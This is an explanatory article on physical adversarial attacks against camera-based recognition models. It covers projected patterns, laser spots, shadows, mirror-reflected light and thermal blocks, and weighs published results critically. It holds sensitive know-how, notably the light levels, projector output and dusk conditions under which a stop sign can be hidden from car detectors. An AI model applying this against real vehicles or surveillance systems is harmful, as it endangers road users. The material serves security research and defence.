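# How projected light, raindrops and infrared blocks mislead camera-based recognition

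## How a camera system reads a scene and where an attacker can interfere

A physical adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a real scene, or to a camera's view of it, that makes an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) adds two conditions: the model must have been right before the change, and a person must still recognise the object afterwards. A lamp that floods the camera with light fails the second condition because a person couldn't recognise the object in the resulting picture.

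The first attacks of this kind used printed images. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone and found that a classifier, a model that assigns one label to a whole image or a cropped region, still misclassified them. Stickers for road signs, patterned clothing and spectacle frames followed. Other researchers have since used methods that need no printing, such as casting light or shadow on the object, putting something translucent in front of the lens, or changing the heat that a person gives off. These methods work because the model receives only an array of numbers, and an attacker can interfere with the steps that turn the object into that array.

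### From a stop sign to a label

When a car approaches a stop sign at midday, sunlight falls on the sign, and the red paint absorbs much of it and reflects mainly the red part. The lens of the car's camera focuses a little of that reflected light on the image sensor. Most commercial cameras also have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor, because ordinary sensors respond to some infrared light, which people cannot see and which would spoil the colours.

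The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell measures how much light arrives during the exposure but not its wavelength, so manufacturers cover every cell with a red, green or blue filter, usually arranged in the Bayer pattern. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) notes that each cell therefore delivers one colour value, while the finished picture needs three at every point. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, estimates the missing two from neighbouring cells. It also corrects the white balance. *Learning Digital Camera Pipeline for Extreme Low-Light Imaging* (2019) describes how it estimates the colour of the light in the scene and rescales the raw values to remove the cast. Shutter time and aperture set the exposure, and the chip can brighten or darken the result afterwards by multiplying the values, which *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021)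 calls exposure compensation.

These automatic corrections complicate an attacker's work. The recorded colour differs from the colour a lamp throws on a sign, and a strong extra light can shift the brightness of everything else in the frame. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) therefore brings all its images to a similar lightness before simulating an infrared lamp. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024), a study of infrared laser attacks on road signs, assumes that the attacker does not know the camera's exposure time.

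The picture then goes to a recognition model. A detector finds objects in an image and gives each one a box, a label and a confidence score. Some driving systems use a single detector to locate signs and identify their types. Others work in two stages, with a detector that finds and crops out any traffic sign and a classifier that labels the crop. Sato and colleagues explain that the single-stage design needs less computation but performs poorly with a large number of sign types, such as the 314 in one dataset. An experiment that gives a classifier cropped signs tests only the second stage of a two-stage system, so it doesn't show whether the detector would have found the sign.

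### What visible, near-infrared and thermal cameras record

An ordinary colour camera records visible light reflected by objects. A near-infrared camera records reflected light from the band just beyond red, and is often the same camera without its infrared-blocking filter. The sensor's red, green and blue filters let some near-infrared through, and the processor has no colour for it, so it appears as purple, magenta or even orange. Many surveillance cameras switch between the two modes. In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how these cameras record in colour by day with the infrared-blocking filter in place, then remove it at night and light the scene with a ring of near-infrared lamps around the lens.

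Some car makers leave the filter out. Zimmer and colleagues say this is partly because the filter adds cost, worsens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. It is hard to establish how many cars lack the filter, because manufacturers seldom publish the details. Sato and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3 does not have one. Researchers who attack cameras without the filter tend to recommend it as protection, most recently Kühr (2026) in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*.

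A thermal camera instead records the longer-wave radiation that warm objects emit, so it needs no sunlight or lamp. In the usual grey-scale picture, warm surfaces are pale and cool ones dark, so a pedestrian appears as a light figure against a darker street. Ink on a shirt hardly shows if it is the same temperature as the cloth around it, but a warm pad under the shirt is visible. Thermal radiation and near-infrared light are both called "infrared", but the infrared-cut filter that keeps near-infrared light out of a colour camera has no use in a thermal one.

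### Three places to interfere

An attacker can change the light that falls on the scene. A projector or a laser adds light to part of a sign, a mirror redirects sunlight onto it, and a piece of card blocks sunlight from reaching it. The attacker doesn't have to alter the sign or touch the camera.

An attacker can also interfere with the light's path in front of the sensor. A translucent film or a drop of water on the lens blurs or tints part of the picture without changing the object or its lighting. This affects whatever the camera points at, whereas a spot of light on a road sign affects only that sign. However, either a person or the weather has to put the film or water on the lens.

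The heat an object emits matters only for thermal cameras. Researchers have used bulbs, insulating material, and hot and cold blocks to change a person's thermal outline.

Unlike all of these, an opaque sticker replaces the surface it covers. Projected light mixes with what the surface already reflects, including daylight. Sato and colleagues note that strong ambient light lowers the contrast of a projected pattern and can make the attack fail. An advantage for the attacker is that light leaves nothing behind once the source is off. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) also notes that light patterns are easy to adapt, unlike printed ones.

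The distinction between patches and other attacks is not always clear. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, hide warming and cooling pads out of sight inside clothing, but still call their method "a patch-based attack". In a thermal image, the pads do appear as patches, a handful of small rectangles at fixed places on the body. Sato and colleagues describe their laser spot in much the same way, because it alters a small, bounded part of the sign, and they tested it against a defence designed for patches. Surveys also classify these attacks differently. Wei and colleagues list a shadow attack under patches and projectors under light, while Fang and colleagues list the shadow attack under light and group projectors with attacks on the imaging device.

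It is useful to sort attacks both by their physical cause, which determines what equipment an attacker needs and who might notice, and by the shape they produce in the image, which determines what software defences could work.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters, and can calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs. An attacker without access to the target can also optimise a disturbance on their own model and hope it works on the target too. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) calls this grey-box, whereas Wei and colleagues count it as black-box, so readers can't tell from the label alone what an experiment assumed.

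Many "black-box" attacks need more access than the term may suggest, because their search uses the model's confidence scores to detect whether a change helped slightly. Zimmer and colleagues suppose that an attacker might get these scores through a vehicle's debug interface or by watching the dashboard of their own car. A dashboard would normally show a sign symbol without a probability, which gives the attacker much less information.

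Attacks also differ in their goals. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the clean image and $\delta$ for the disturbance. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. A targeted attack must produce one wrong label $y^{*}$ chosen in advance, so that $f(x+\delta) = y^{*}$. A hiding attack makes a detector miss the object. Targeted attacks are the hardest of the three, and Zimmer and colleagues consider them the most dangerous on the road, since a car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit may drive on.

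### Searching over a few numbers

Digital attacks alter the image file after the camera has produced it, and can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Most of this effect is lost in the physical world because a real camera loses very small differences, as Fang and colleagues explain, and a change of distance or angle moves the pattern to other pixels. Physical tools are also less precise. An attacker with a laser pointer can control only the position, size, brightness and perhaps colour of a spot.

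Researchers describe the disturbance with a few physical quantities and search over those. Hu and colleagues give each infrared block a position, a length, an angle and a shade of grey. Position takes two numbers, so each block needs five, and the seven blocks of their main experiment need at most 35, compared with 173,056 pixel values in the 416 by 416 input image. Zimmer and colleagues, who want finer patterns, group the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image into 1,024 squares of seven by seven pixels and choose among those. A smaller search space helps black-box attackers most, because they have no gradient to follow and must query the model for every trial.

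Four search methods turn up repeatedly:

- Random search draws settings at random within the permitted limits, tries each one and keeps the best.
- A genetic algorithm starts from a population of candidate settings, combines parts of the better ones, alters a few values at random and repeats this over many generations.
- Differential evolution also keeps a population, but builds a new candidate by adding the scaled difference between two members to a third. The newcomer replaces its parent only if it does better.
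- Particle swarm optimisation treats each candidate as a moving point. At every step the point heads partly towards the best setting it has found itself and partly towards the best that any point has found.

Hu and colleagues used differential evolution with 100 candidates over ten rounds. In each round they took one candidate, added half the difference between two others, mixed the result with the parent's values and ran the detector on the simulated picture. The lower the detector's confidence that a person was there, the better the candidate.

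### Expectation over transformation

A setting that works in one simulated picture may fail as soon as the car moves a metre. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by building the movement into the search, a method they named expectation over transformation, or EOT. For a targeted attack the objective is

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

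Here $x$ is the original image or surface and $x'$ is the altered one. $T$ is a distribution of viewing changes, such as rotations, distances, brightness levels and camera noise, and $t$ is one change drawn from it. $P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives to the chosen wrong label after that change. The function $d$ measures how much the altered version differs from the original, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for that difference. The program searches for the alteration that makes the wrong label most likely on average over many simulated views, while staying close to the original appearance. It cannot average over every possible view, so it draws a fresh sample of them at each step.

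The original method needs white-box access, because it follows the model's gradient. The same idea carries over to a black-box search, which only has to average the model's outputs. Leaving out some notation, Hu and colleagues solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[V_{\text{obj}}\big(t(S(x, \theta))\big)\big]$$

where $\theta$ holds the block settings, $S$ draws the simulated blocks on the person in image $x$, and $V_{\text{obj}}$ is the detector's confidence that the person is there. The penalty term has gone. Fixed limits on the settings keep the blocks within reason.

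Athalye and colleagues tested their method on a 3D-printed turtle with a surface pattern meant to make a classifier label it "rifle". They photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. For a baseball meant to be labelled "espresso", the corresponding counts were 59, 31 and 10. The method protects a disturbance only against the changes that its designer simulated, and Athalye and colleagues found that a larger range of transformations generally requires a larger disturbance. For an attack with light, that probably means a bigger or brighter spot, which people notice more easily.

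### Counting successes: ASR and AP

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a system's correct results that become wrong when the attack is added. If a detector finds 100 people in a set of pictures, then misses 40 of them after the researchers add the disturbance, the ASR is 40%. People the detector missed in the clean pictures do not count, because the attack did not cause those misses.

An ASR depends on which errors count as success. The turtle's success rate is 82% if only "rifle" counts and 98% if any wrong label does. An ASR also needs a note on whether software added the disturbance to an existing image (a digital test) or a camera photographed the real thing (a physical test).

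Average precision (AP) measures the detector's overall performance, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. It combines recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its boxes that are correct. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two cover together. To calculate AP, researchers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, as Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018) describe in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*.

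Suppose the 100 people in the example are all the people in the pictures. If the detector under attack finds 60 of them and produces no false boxes, the AP is 60%. If the attack also causes high-confidence false boxes, the AP drops below 60%, but the ASR stays at 40% because it ignores false alarms. Neither number measures how much the search contributed. To measure that, researchers need an unoptimised baseline, with the same kind of disturbance placed at random or by a simple rule, because a large enough block or a bright enough spot will cause some errors wherever it lands.

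## Patterns cast by a projector

An attacker can use a computer to set the colour of every point in a projector's beam. In an early test, described in *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) fixed a printed picture of a horse to an office wall and projected onto it a black 32 by 32 grid with one coloured square. They used differential evolution to choose five numbers, two for the square's position and three for its colour. For each candidate, the projector lit the print, a webcam photographed it and a classifier scored the photo. The classifier's probability for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. With a toy car in place of the print, "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and "truck" rose from 11% to 57%.

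Those figures come from one print and one toy. Nichols and Jasper then tried ten toy figures, one for each class the classifier knew, and compared the optimised square with plain white light and with a randomly placed square. They also changed the grid's background from black to white and dimmed the projector with a filter, which made the readings steadier. Four figures (the car, bird, horse and ship) kept a score of practically 100% under every kind of light, even though a car and a horse had been the successes of the earlier trial. The other six gave these average probabilities for the correct class:

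| Figure | No projection | White light | Random square | Optimised square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 100.0% | 15.1% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Cat | 99.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Deer | 99.9% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 47.3% |
| Dog | 99.3% | 51.2% | 48.2% | 38.6% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Truck | 100.0% | 83.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

The optimised square had the lowest average only for the deer and the dog. The comparison slightly understates how well the search did, because its average seems to include all 200 candidates, good and bad. Still, plain white light alone ruined the scores for the aeroplane, cat and frog, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the classifier is fragile than that optimising the pattern helps.

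The classifier was easy to fool because it sorted 32 by 32 pixel pictures into just ten classes. In *SPAA*, Huang and Ling (2020) tried the one-square method on three larger classifiers that choose among 1,000 classes, and no targeted attack worked. After they enlarged the square to 41 by 41 pixels in a 256 by 256 projection, it caused untargeted errors in one to three of 13 scenes, depending on the classifier.

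Testing every candidate with a real projection is also slow. Huang and Ling note that estimating a gradient this way for a 256 by 256 colour projection would require 196,608 real projections for a single step. Later researchers therefore photograph the scene under known patterns, build a model that predicts what the camera will record, and run the search on the model.

### A formula for projector, surface and camera

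The most explicit of these models comes from Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, who call their method OPAD. For each point $u$ in the picture they write

$$g_u = V_u\,\mathcal{M}(p_u) + b_u$$

Here $p_u$ holds the red, green and blue values that the computer sends to the projector. The function $\mathcal{M}$ converts them into the light that the projector emits, which does not rise in proportion to the input. The three-by-three matrix $V_u$ describes how much of each projected colour reaches each of the camera's colour channels after reflecting off the surface. The offset $b_u$ is the light that reaches the camera from everything else in the room, and $g_u$ is the recorded colour. Six photographs under known patterns are enough to estimate the whole model.

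The search starts with a change to the camera's picture, computed by an ordinary digital attack. The program runs the formula backwards to find the projection that would cause this change, limits it to values the projector can produce, then runs the formula forwards to calculate how much of the change remains. It repeats this for about 20 rounds.

A made-up example with one colour channel shows why projected patterns work poorly on some objects. Suppose recorded values run from 0 to 1 and the room's own light gives $b = 0.2$. On pale wool with $V = 0.6$, the projector can move the reading anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. On a dark surface with $V = 0.05$, it can raise the reading only to 0.25, whatever the pattern. It can't bring either reading below 0.2, because a projector only adds light. It also can't raise a reading much if it is already close to 1, which is why Gnanasambandam and colleagues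 list a bright red shirt among the hard cases, along with shiny objects such as an apple.

Their measurements fit this account. They tried 64 targeted attacks, 16 on each of four objects, and 31 succeeded. All 16 worked on a cardigan, eight on a basketball, four on a mug and three on a teddy bear. The choice of classifier mattered much less, with 17 of 32 attacks succeeding on one and 14 of 32 on the other.

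Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested whether the point-by-point correction helped by trying to make a classifier label a book as each of 15 other things. Ten attempts worked with the full model and three with an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole picture. They also made a classifier label a real metal stop sign outdoors as a speed limit. In further tests on the sign, the attack still worked when the camera shifted by 30 degrees, but failed when the camera zoomed out too far or when its sensitivity was so high that many pixels reached their maximum value.

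In all these tests, the "clean" picture already included even projector light. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that most classifiers still work under this light. That may be true of the larger ones they used, but the table of toy figures shows that a small classifier can fail under white light alone. They also say that their attack cannot be made unnoticeable. Light is lost in the projector and at the surface, so the pattern has to be stronger than in a digital attack. It remained visible in their tests with the book.

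### Stop signs at five light levels

*SLAP*, short for "short-lived adversarial perturbations", is the more relevant experiment for a camera system on the road. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) wanted to project a pattern that would hide a stop sign from an approaching car and disappear when the projector was off.

They projected 27 flat colours onto the sign, using three levels each of red, green and blue, and filmed the results. They then fitted a small neural network to predict the colour the camera will record from the surface colour and the projected colour, rather than modelling the physics. The network applies the same rule to all points of the same surface colour, whereas OPAD has a separate matrix for every point. The fitted model shows that projection, unlike a printed sticker, limits the attacker to a narrow range of colours. White parts of the sign can take on bluish tones,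 but red parts stay some shade of red.

With the model in place, the program looks for the projection $w$ that solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,m}\big[J\big(f(t + m \cdot P(x,w))\big)\big] + \lambda\,\lVert P(x,w)-x\rVert_p + \mathrm{TV}(w)$$

where $x$ is the picture of the sign, $P(x,w)$ the predicted picture of the sign under the projection, $t$ a random road background, and $m$ a random change of viewing angle, size or rotation. $f$ is the recognition model and $J$ the confidence it gives to "stop sign". The average over $t$ and $m$ is expectation over transformation again. The term with $\lambda$ holds down the total change. $\mathrm{TV}$ stands for total variation and penalises sharp jumps between neighbouring colours, which a camera would blur. To keep the pattern readable at a distance, Lovisotto and colleagues also built it from a grid of 25 by 25 flat cells.

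The target was a real 60 cm stop sign in a lecture theatre, with the projector two metres away. At full white, the projector put about 800 lux on the sign. Lux measures how much visible light lands on each square metre. The researchers set the other light in the room to five levels between 120 and 600 lux, computed new patterns for each level, and filmed the sign from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. They tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and the slower Mask R-CNN, and two classifiers that receive a cropped sign, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN. The table gives the share of video frames in which each model failed to recognise the stop sign when the pattern had been optimised against that model.

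| Light in the room | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

These miss rates include any frames that a model would have got wrong without the projection. The researchers found few such frames, mostly with LISA-CNN. The figures are also approximate. In a separate test of defences, the undefended GTSRB-CNN missed 56.5% of frames at 300 lux and 12.8% at 600, and LISA-CNN missed 69.1% at 600.

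Mask R-CNN resisted the projected patterns best. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it sometimes recognised a stop sign from the octagonal outline alone, which coloured light does not change. But it takes 300 milliseconds to process an image, compared with 22 for YOLOv3, so a car maker that chose it for its robustness would get slower recognition.

Lovisotto and colleagues also tested whether a pattern made for one model works on another. At 120 lux, patterns made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames, and those made for YOLOv3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. Neither had any effect on GTSRB-CNN. Both hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested, but the researchers sent only one frame per second and left out distances over six metres, where the service missed most signs anyway. At 600 lux, the service missed the sign in 24% of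 frames with the Mask R-CNN patterns and 17% with the YOLOv3 patterns.

The road test took place on a private road shortly before sunset in October, when the sign received about 120 lux. A car with its headlights on drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h while a phone inside filmed it from 18 metres away to about 7 metres. The researchers reused the patterns from the lecture theatre without measuring the scene again. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and both detectors failed in more than 77% of frames. This is strong evidence that the indoor results carry over to a real approach at dusk, but the test provides no evidence about midday.

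### Projector light against daylight

The reason for the decline in brighter rooms is a matter of simple arithmetic. If a projector gives out $\Phi$ lumens and spreads them evenly over an area $A$, it adds

$$E_{\text{proj}} = \frac{\Phi}{A} = \frac{2{,}000\ \text{lumens}}{1\ \text{m}^2} = 2{,}000\ \text{lux}$$

Take 10,000 lux as a round value for an overcast day and 100,000 lux for full sun. The projector then adds 20% to the light on an overcast day and 2% in full sun. (Lovisotto and colleagues use a lower value of about 18,000 lux for a sunny day, which would make it 11%.)

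A projected pattern depends on the contrast between a point the projector lights fully and a neighbouring point it leaves dark. If both have the same surface colour, the lit point is brighter by a factor of $1 + E_{\text{proj}}/E_{\text{ambient}}$, where $E_{\text{proj}}$ is the light from the projector and $E_{\text{ambient}}$ is all the other light on the scene.

| Setting | Other light | Projector light | Projector light as share of other light | Lit point against unlit point |
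|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAP, darkest room | 120 lux | 800 lux | 667% | 7.7 times |
| SLAP, middle level | 300 lux | 800 lux | 267% | 3.7 times |
| SLAP, brightest room | 600 lux | 800 lux | 133% | 2.3 times |
| Overcast day | 10,000 lux | 2,000 lux | 20% | 1.2 times |
| Full sun | 100,000 lux | 2,000 lux | 2% | 1.02 times |

Even in the brightest room, the projector at full white was brighter than all the other lamps combined, but Mask R-CNN still recognised the sign in nearly every frame. The attack worked against that detector only when the projected light was several times stronger than the light from the other lamps.

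The camera's automatic exposure makes the attack even harder in bright light. In SLAP's measurements, the camera used to record the colours shortened its exposure from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux. At the same sensitivity, the shorter exposure would leave about a quarter as much signal on the sensor from the same projected light.

At 600 lux, the program could not find a good pattern even in simulation, because the colours it needed were no longer available. For GTSRB-CNN, the final value of the quantity that the program tries to minimise was 0.01 at 120 lux and 9.12 at 600. The colour model's accuracy does not explain this failure, since its prediction error was smaller at 600 lux than at 120.

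A stronger projector moves the limit only a little. To match the ratio of the darkest room on an overcast day, an attacker would need about 67,000 lux on the sign. For a 60 cm square, which has an area of 0.36 square metres, that takes 24,000 lumens if no light misses it, or 240,000 lumens in full sun. Lovisotto and colleagues report that common office projectors produce 2,000 to 3,000 lumens and the largest event projectors produce tens of thousands. An attacker needs less light against a more fragile model. YOLOv3 and LISA-CNN still failed almost always at the 300-lux ratio, which corresponds to about 9,600 lumens on an overcast day. These extrapolations assume that only the ratio matters. They also understate the projector output needed, because the projector in the experiment produced about 2,200 lumens but delivered only 800 lux, so most of its light must have missed the sign.

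Distance also dims the projection, because the beam spreads. Lovisotto and colleagues calculate that a 5,000-lumen projector with a long-range lens could still deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres, and a 12,000-lumen one from 13 metres. They conclude that the attack is feasible when ambient light is below about 400 lux, which means near sunrise or sunset or under very dark cloud. A laser is less limited by distance and ambient light because it concentrates its light on a much smaller spot.

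### Keeping the pattern faint

SLAP's projections are easy to see. Huang and Ling wanted a pattern that a person might overlook, which required a more detailed prediction of the camera's picture. Their method, SPAA (stealthy projector-based adversarial attack), uses a neural network called PCNet to predict how a projected image will look when photographed. One part of the network warps the image to fit its position in the camera's view, and another predicts the resulting colours. PCNet also receives a photograph of the scene under plain grey light and a mask marking where the projector's light falls directly. It must be retrained for each scene on 500 pairs of projected and photographed images. Collecting the pairs took three minutes, and training took six and a half.

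The search starts from a plain grey projection. In each of 50 rounds, PCNet predicts the resulting photograph, and the program checks how confident the classifier is in the wrong label and how much the photograph differs from the grey-lit one. If the confidence is below 90%, or the difference is below a preset minimum, the program adjusts the projection to fool the classifier more. Otherwise, it takes a smaller step to make the pattern fainter. At the end, it keeps the faintest version that still fools the classifier in simulation.

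Although the method aims at stealth, it requires a minimum change as a safety margin, because PCNet's predictions are imperfect and a pattern that only just fools the classifier in simulation will often fail when projected onto the real object. Raising the minimum makes attacks more likely to succeed but also makes the pattern more visible. In 13 scenes with ten target labels each, targeted attacks on three classifiers succeeded 41.5%, 73.1% and 69.2% of the time at the lowest setting, and 76.9%, 97.7% and 94.6% at the highest. Untargeted attacks succeeded in every scene at all but the lowest setting.

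Huang and Ling compared SPAA with a two-step method, which first computes a digital attack on the photograph and then uses another network to find the projection that would produce it. At the lowest SPAA setting, the two methods changed the colours by a similar amount, according to a formula that estimates how different two colours look to a person. The two-step method reached only 20.0%, 40.8% and 33.9%. In one example, its digital attack put part of the pattern in the shadow behind a bucket, where the projector's light could not reach.

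These results apply to a fixed camera about a metre and a half from the object. Huang and Ling list sensitivity to surrounding light as a limitation, as one would expect from the daylight calculation. A faint pattern starts with even less contrast than SLAP's bold one, so surrounding light can wash it out more easily.

### One projection for several viewpoints

If the camera moves, part of the pattern may be out of view or hidden behind the object. An attacker also may not know which classifier the camera feeds. Work from the SPAA research group addresses both problems.

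In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) optimised a single pattern against three classifiers and concentrated it on the parts of the object that those classifiers relied on most. They tested it on ten objects from seven camera positions and zoom settings, with turns of up to 30 degrees. It caused errors in 82.0% of cases, against 64.7% for SPAA, which was allowed a separate pattern for each classifier. Concentrating the pattern made it fainter but did not raise the average success rate. A version without this step also reached 82.0%, so the gain must have come from attacking the three classifiers together. Against four classifiers not used in the search, CAPAA's advantage over SPAA was only two to four percentage points. Li and colleagues also say that their search uses only one camera position, so the method does not really account for movement.

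Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, account for changes in viewpoint while searching for a pattern. They photograph the object from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns and reconstruct it using Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a three-dimensional cloud of small, soft-edged discs. Each disc has a position, orientation, size and opacity, as well as a colour and a roughness that determine how it reflects light. The program uses this reconstruction to compute what the camera would see from any of the 18 viewpoints under any projection. Like SPAA, it alternates between adjusting the pattern to fool the classifiers and making it fainter, but it averages over all viewpoints and three classifiers. It adjusts the pattern towards misclassification whenever any combination of viewpoint and classifier falls short of the required confidence.

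The tests used five scenes, with 20 new viewpoints for each, and the researchers photographed the real projection every time.

| Method | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% |

VIPA's patterns were on average no more visible than those of the older methods, as measured by the colour-difference formula. CAPAA beat SPAA by 17 points in untargeted attacks in its own tests but had no lead in these, so such rankings depend a good deal on the scenes, viewpoints and classifiers researchers choose.

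The untargeted figures may also overstate the pattern's effect. Han and colleagues treated the label a classifier gave the scene most often under plain grey light as the true one, and counted any other label as a success. They did not exclude viewpoints from which the classifier would have given a different label anyway, so the pattern may not have caused some of the successes in the 74.9%. This matters much less for the targeted attacks, because a classifier is unlikely to give the chosen wrong label by chance.

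In a further experiment, Han and colleagues varied only the number of viewpoints in the search, which gives better evidence that the extra viewpoints cause the improvement. With one viewpoint, untargeted attacks succeeded in 50.7% of cases and targeted ones in 10.2%. With nine, the rates were 79.3% and 29.4%, and with all 18 they were 90.9% and 51.5%. The researchers used three new scenes because they had already taken the original five apart. The change of scenes explains why 18 viewpoints give 90.9% here and 74.9% in the main test, and shows how much the result depends on the object.

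The term "view-invariant" in VIPA's full title is therefore too strong, since the method misses its chosen label in two cases out of three. None of the methods could make a classifier label a teddy bear as sunscreen. Dark surfaces are hard to reconstruct well because they absorb too much of the projected light, and so is a leafy plant, because too many of its parts are hidden behind others. Han and colleagues list the camera positions in detail for only one scene, where all 20 were between 63 and 75 cm from the object, far closer than a car is to a stop sign.

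The object must also stay still from the first photograph to the final projection. Reconstruction takes about 15 minutes and the search another 30 to 45, and even a slight shift often forces the researchers to start again. A road sign on a post would meet this condition, unlike a person walking past a camera.

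## Laser spots, shadows and reflected sunlight on road signs

A projector spreads its light over a whole sign, so daylight easily washes it out. Between 2021 and 2023, four teams instead used a laser pointer, a piece of card or a mirror to cast one or a few plain shapes on the target. Most of these shapes can be described with only five to ten numbers, whereas a projected pattern can have a different colour at each of thousands of points.

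All four are black-box attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores. The researchers use software to draw the shape on a photograph of the target, vary it until the label changes, and then recreate it on the real object.

### Shapes described by a few numbers

The earliest of these attacks comes from *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), in which Duan, Mao and colleagues treated a laser beam as a straight line across the picture. Five numbers set its colour, angle, position, width and intensity. For each candidate, the program computes

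$$x_\theta = x + l_\theta$$

where $x$ is the clean photograph, $\theta$ stands for the five settings and $l_\theta$ is the light that the simulated beam adds at each pixel. The search picks a setting at random, moves it a step up or down, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence falls. A greedy search like this often gets stuck at a point that no single step improves, so the program starts again from new random settings, up to 200 times. The restarts matter a lot. The success rate in software was 72.8% with one start and 95.1% with 200.

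In *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), Hu, Wang and colleagues replaced the line with a group of round dots, a method they called AdvLS. Each dot is described by two numbers for its position and three for its colour. With real lasers they used ten green dots, so only the 20 position numbers had to be found. In each generation, their genetic algorithm replaces the worst tenth of the candidates with copies of the best tenth.

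A shadow takes light away instead of adding it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, used a triangle of shade, which six corner coordinates describe. They worked in the LAB colour space, which stores lightness ($L$) separately from two colour values ($A$ and $B$). For every pixel of the sign inside the triangle, the program sets

$$L' = kL, \qquad A' = A, \qquad B' = B$$

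where $k$ is the share of lightness that remains in the shadow. This is a simplification, but a reasonable one. In 400 photographs of real shadows, the shaded areas kept 43% of their lightness on average, while the colour values stayed at 99% and 90% of their unshaded levels. Before a real attack, the researchers cast an arbitrary shadow on the sign to measure $k$.

Zhong and colleagues first tried to estimate a gradient by slightly moving the corners of the triangular shadow. The estimates were unusable, probably because the coordinates are whole numbers and each pixel is either inside or outside the triangle. They switched to particle swarm optimisation, running it up to five times per image. For real signs, they added expectation over transformation, using ten altered copies of each picture and also varying the shadow's darkness.

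The fourth team, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), used a mirror to reflect a coloured patch of sunlight onto the target. In *RFLA* ("reflected light attack"), they covered the mirror with a coloured transparent sheet and a paper cut-out. The program defines the patch by choosing a circle and placing the corners on its edge, taking the point directly opposite a corner as another corner. A triangle or rectangle then needs nine numbers, for the circle's centre and radius, two angles, the colour and the transparency. A pentagon or hexagon needs ten. The program again searches for these values with particle swarm optimisation.

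The simulation in RFLA is less physically accurate than the one for shadows, and its software tests include some patches that no mirror could produce. It blends the patch's colour with the surface's, and at the highest permitted setting the patch's colour makes up 70% of the result. If a white part of a sign has the value 1 in all three colour channels, blending in 70% pure blue lowers the red channel to 0.3. A mirror, like a projector, can only add light, so it could not remove this red. The camera could darken the red channel by shortening its exposure, but this would darken the rest of the picture too.

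### Results in software

The two laser teams tested their methods on the same classifier, ResNet50, with 1,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a collection of everyday images with 1,000 possible labels. The laser beam caused errors in 95.1% of them, after an average of 834 trial images. AdvLS reached 75.8% with dots of mixed colours and 87.7% with green dots, after 238 and 143 trial images. However, the software test of AdvLS drew dots at random and tried again instead of using the genetic algorithm, so its figures show what repeated random attempts can achieve. Green dots did best in that test, but blue did best in a second experiment in the same paper, so the colour ranking is not reliable.

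Duan and colleagues also digitally added the same beam to every image, without any search. Depending on the beam's colour, the classifier was wrong on 34.0% to 58.9% of images. The beam was partly optimised, because the researchers chose an angle and width that had worked well before. Some of the errors may also have occurred without the beam, since the researchers describe the images as randomly collected and ResNet50 gets about 22% of ImageNet wrong with no beam. A line one pixel wide gave an error rate of 30.8%, but if the sample included the usual share of images that the classifier already got wrong, the line caused only about nine percentage points of that.

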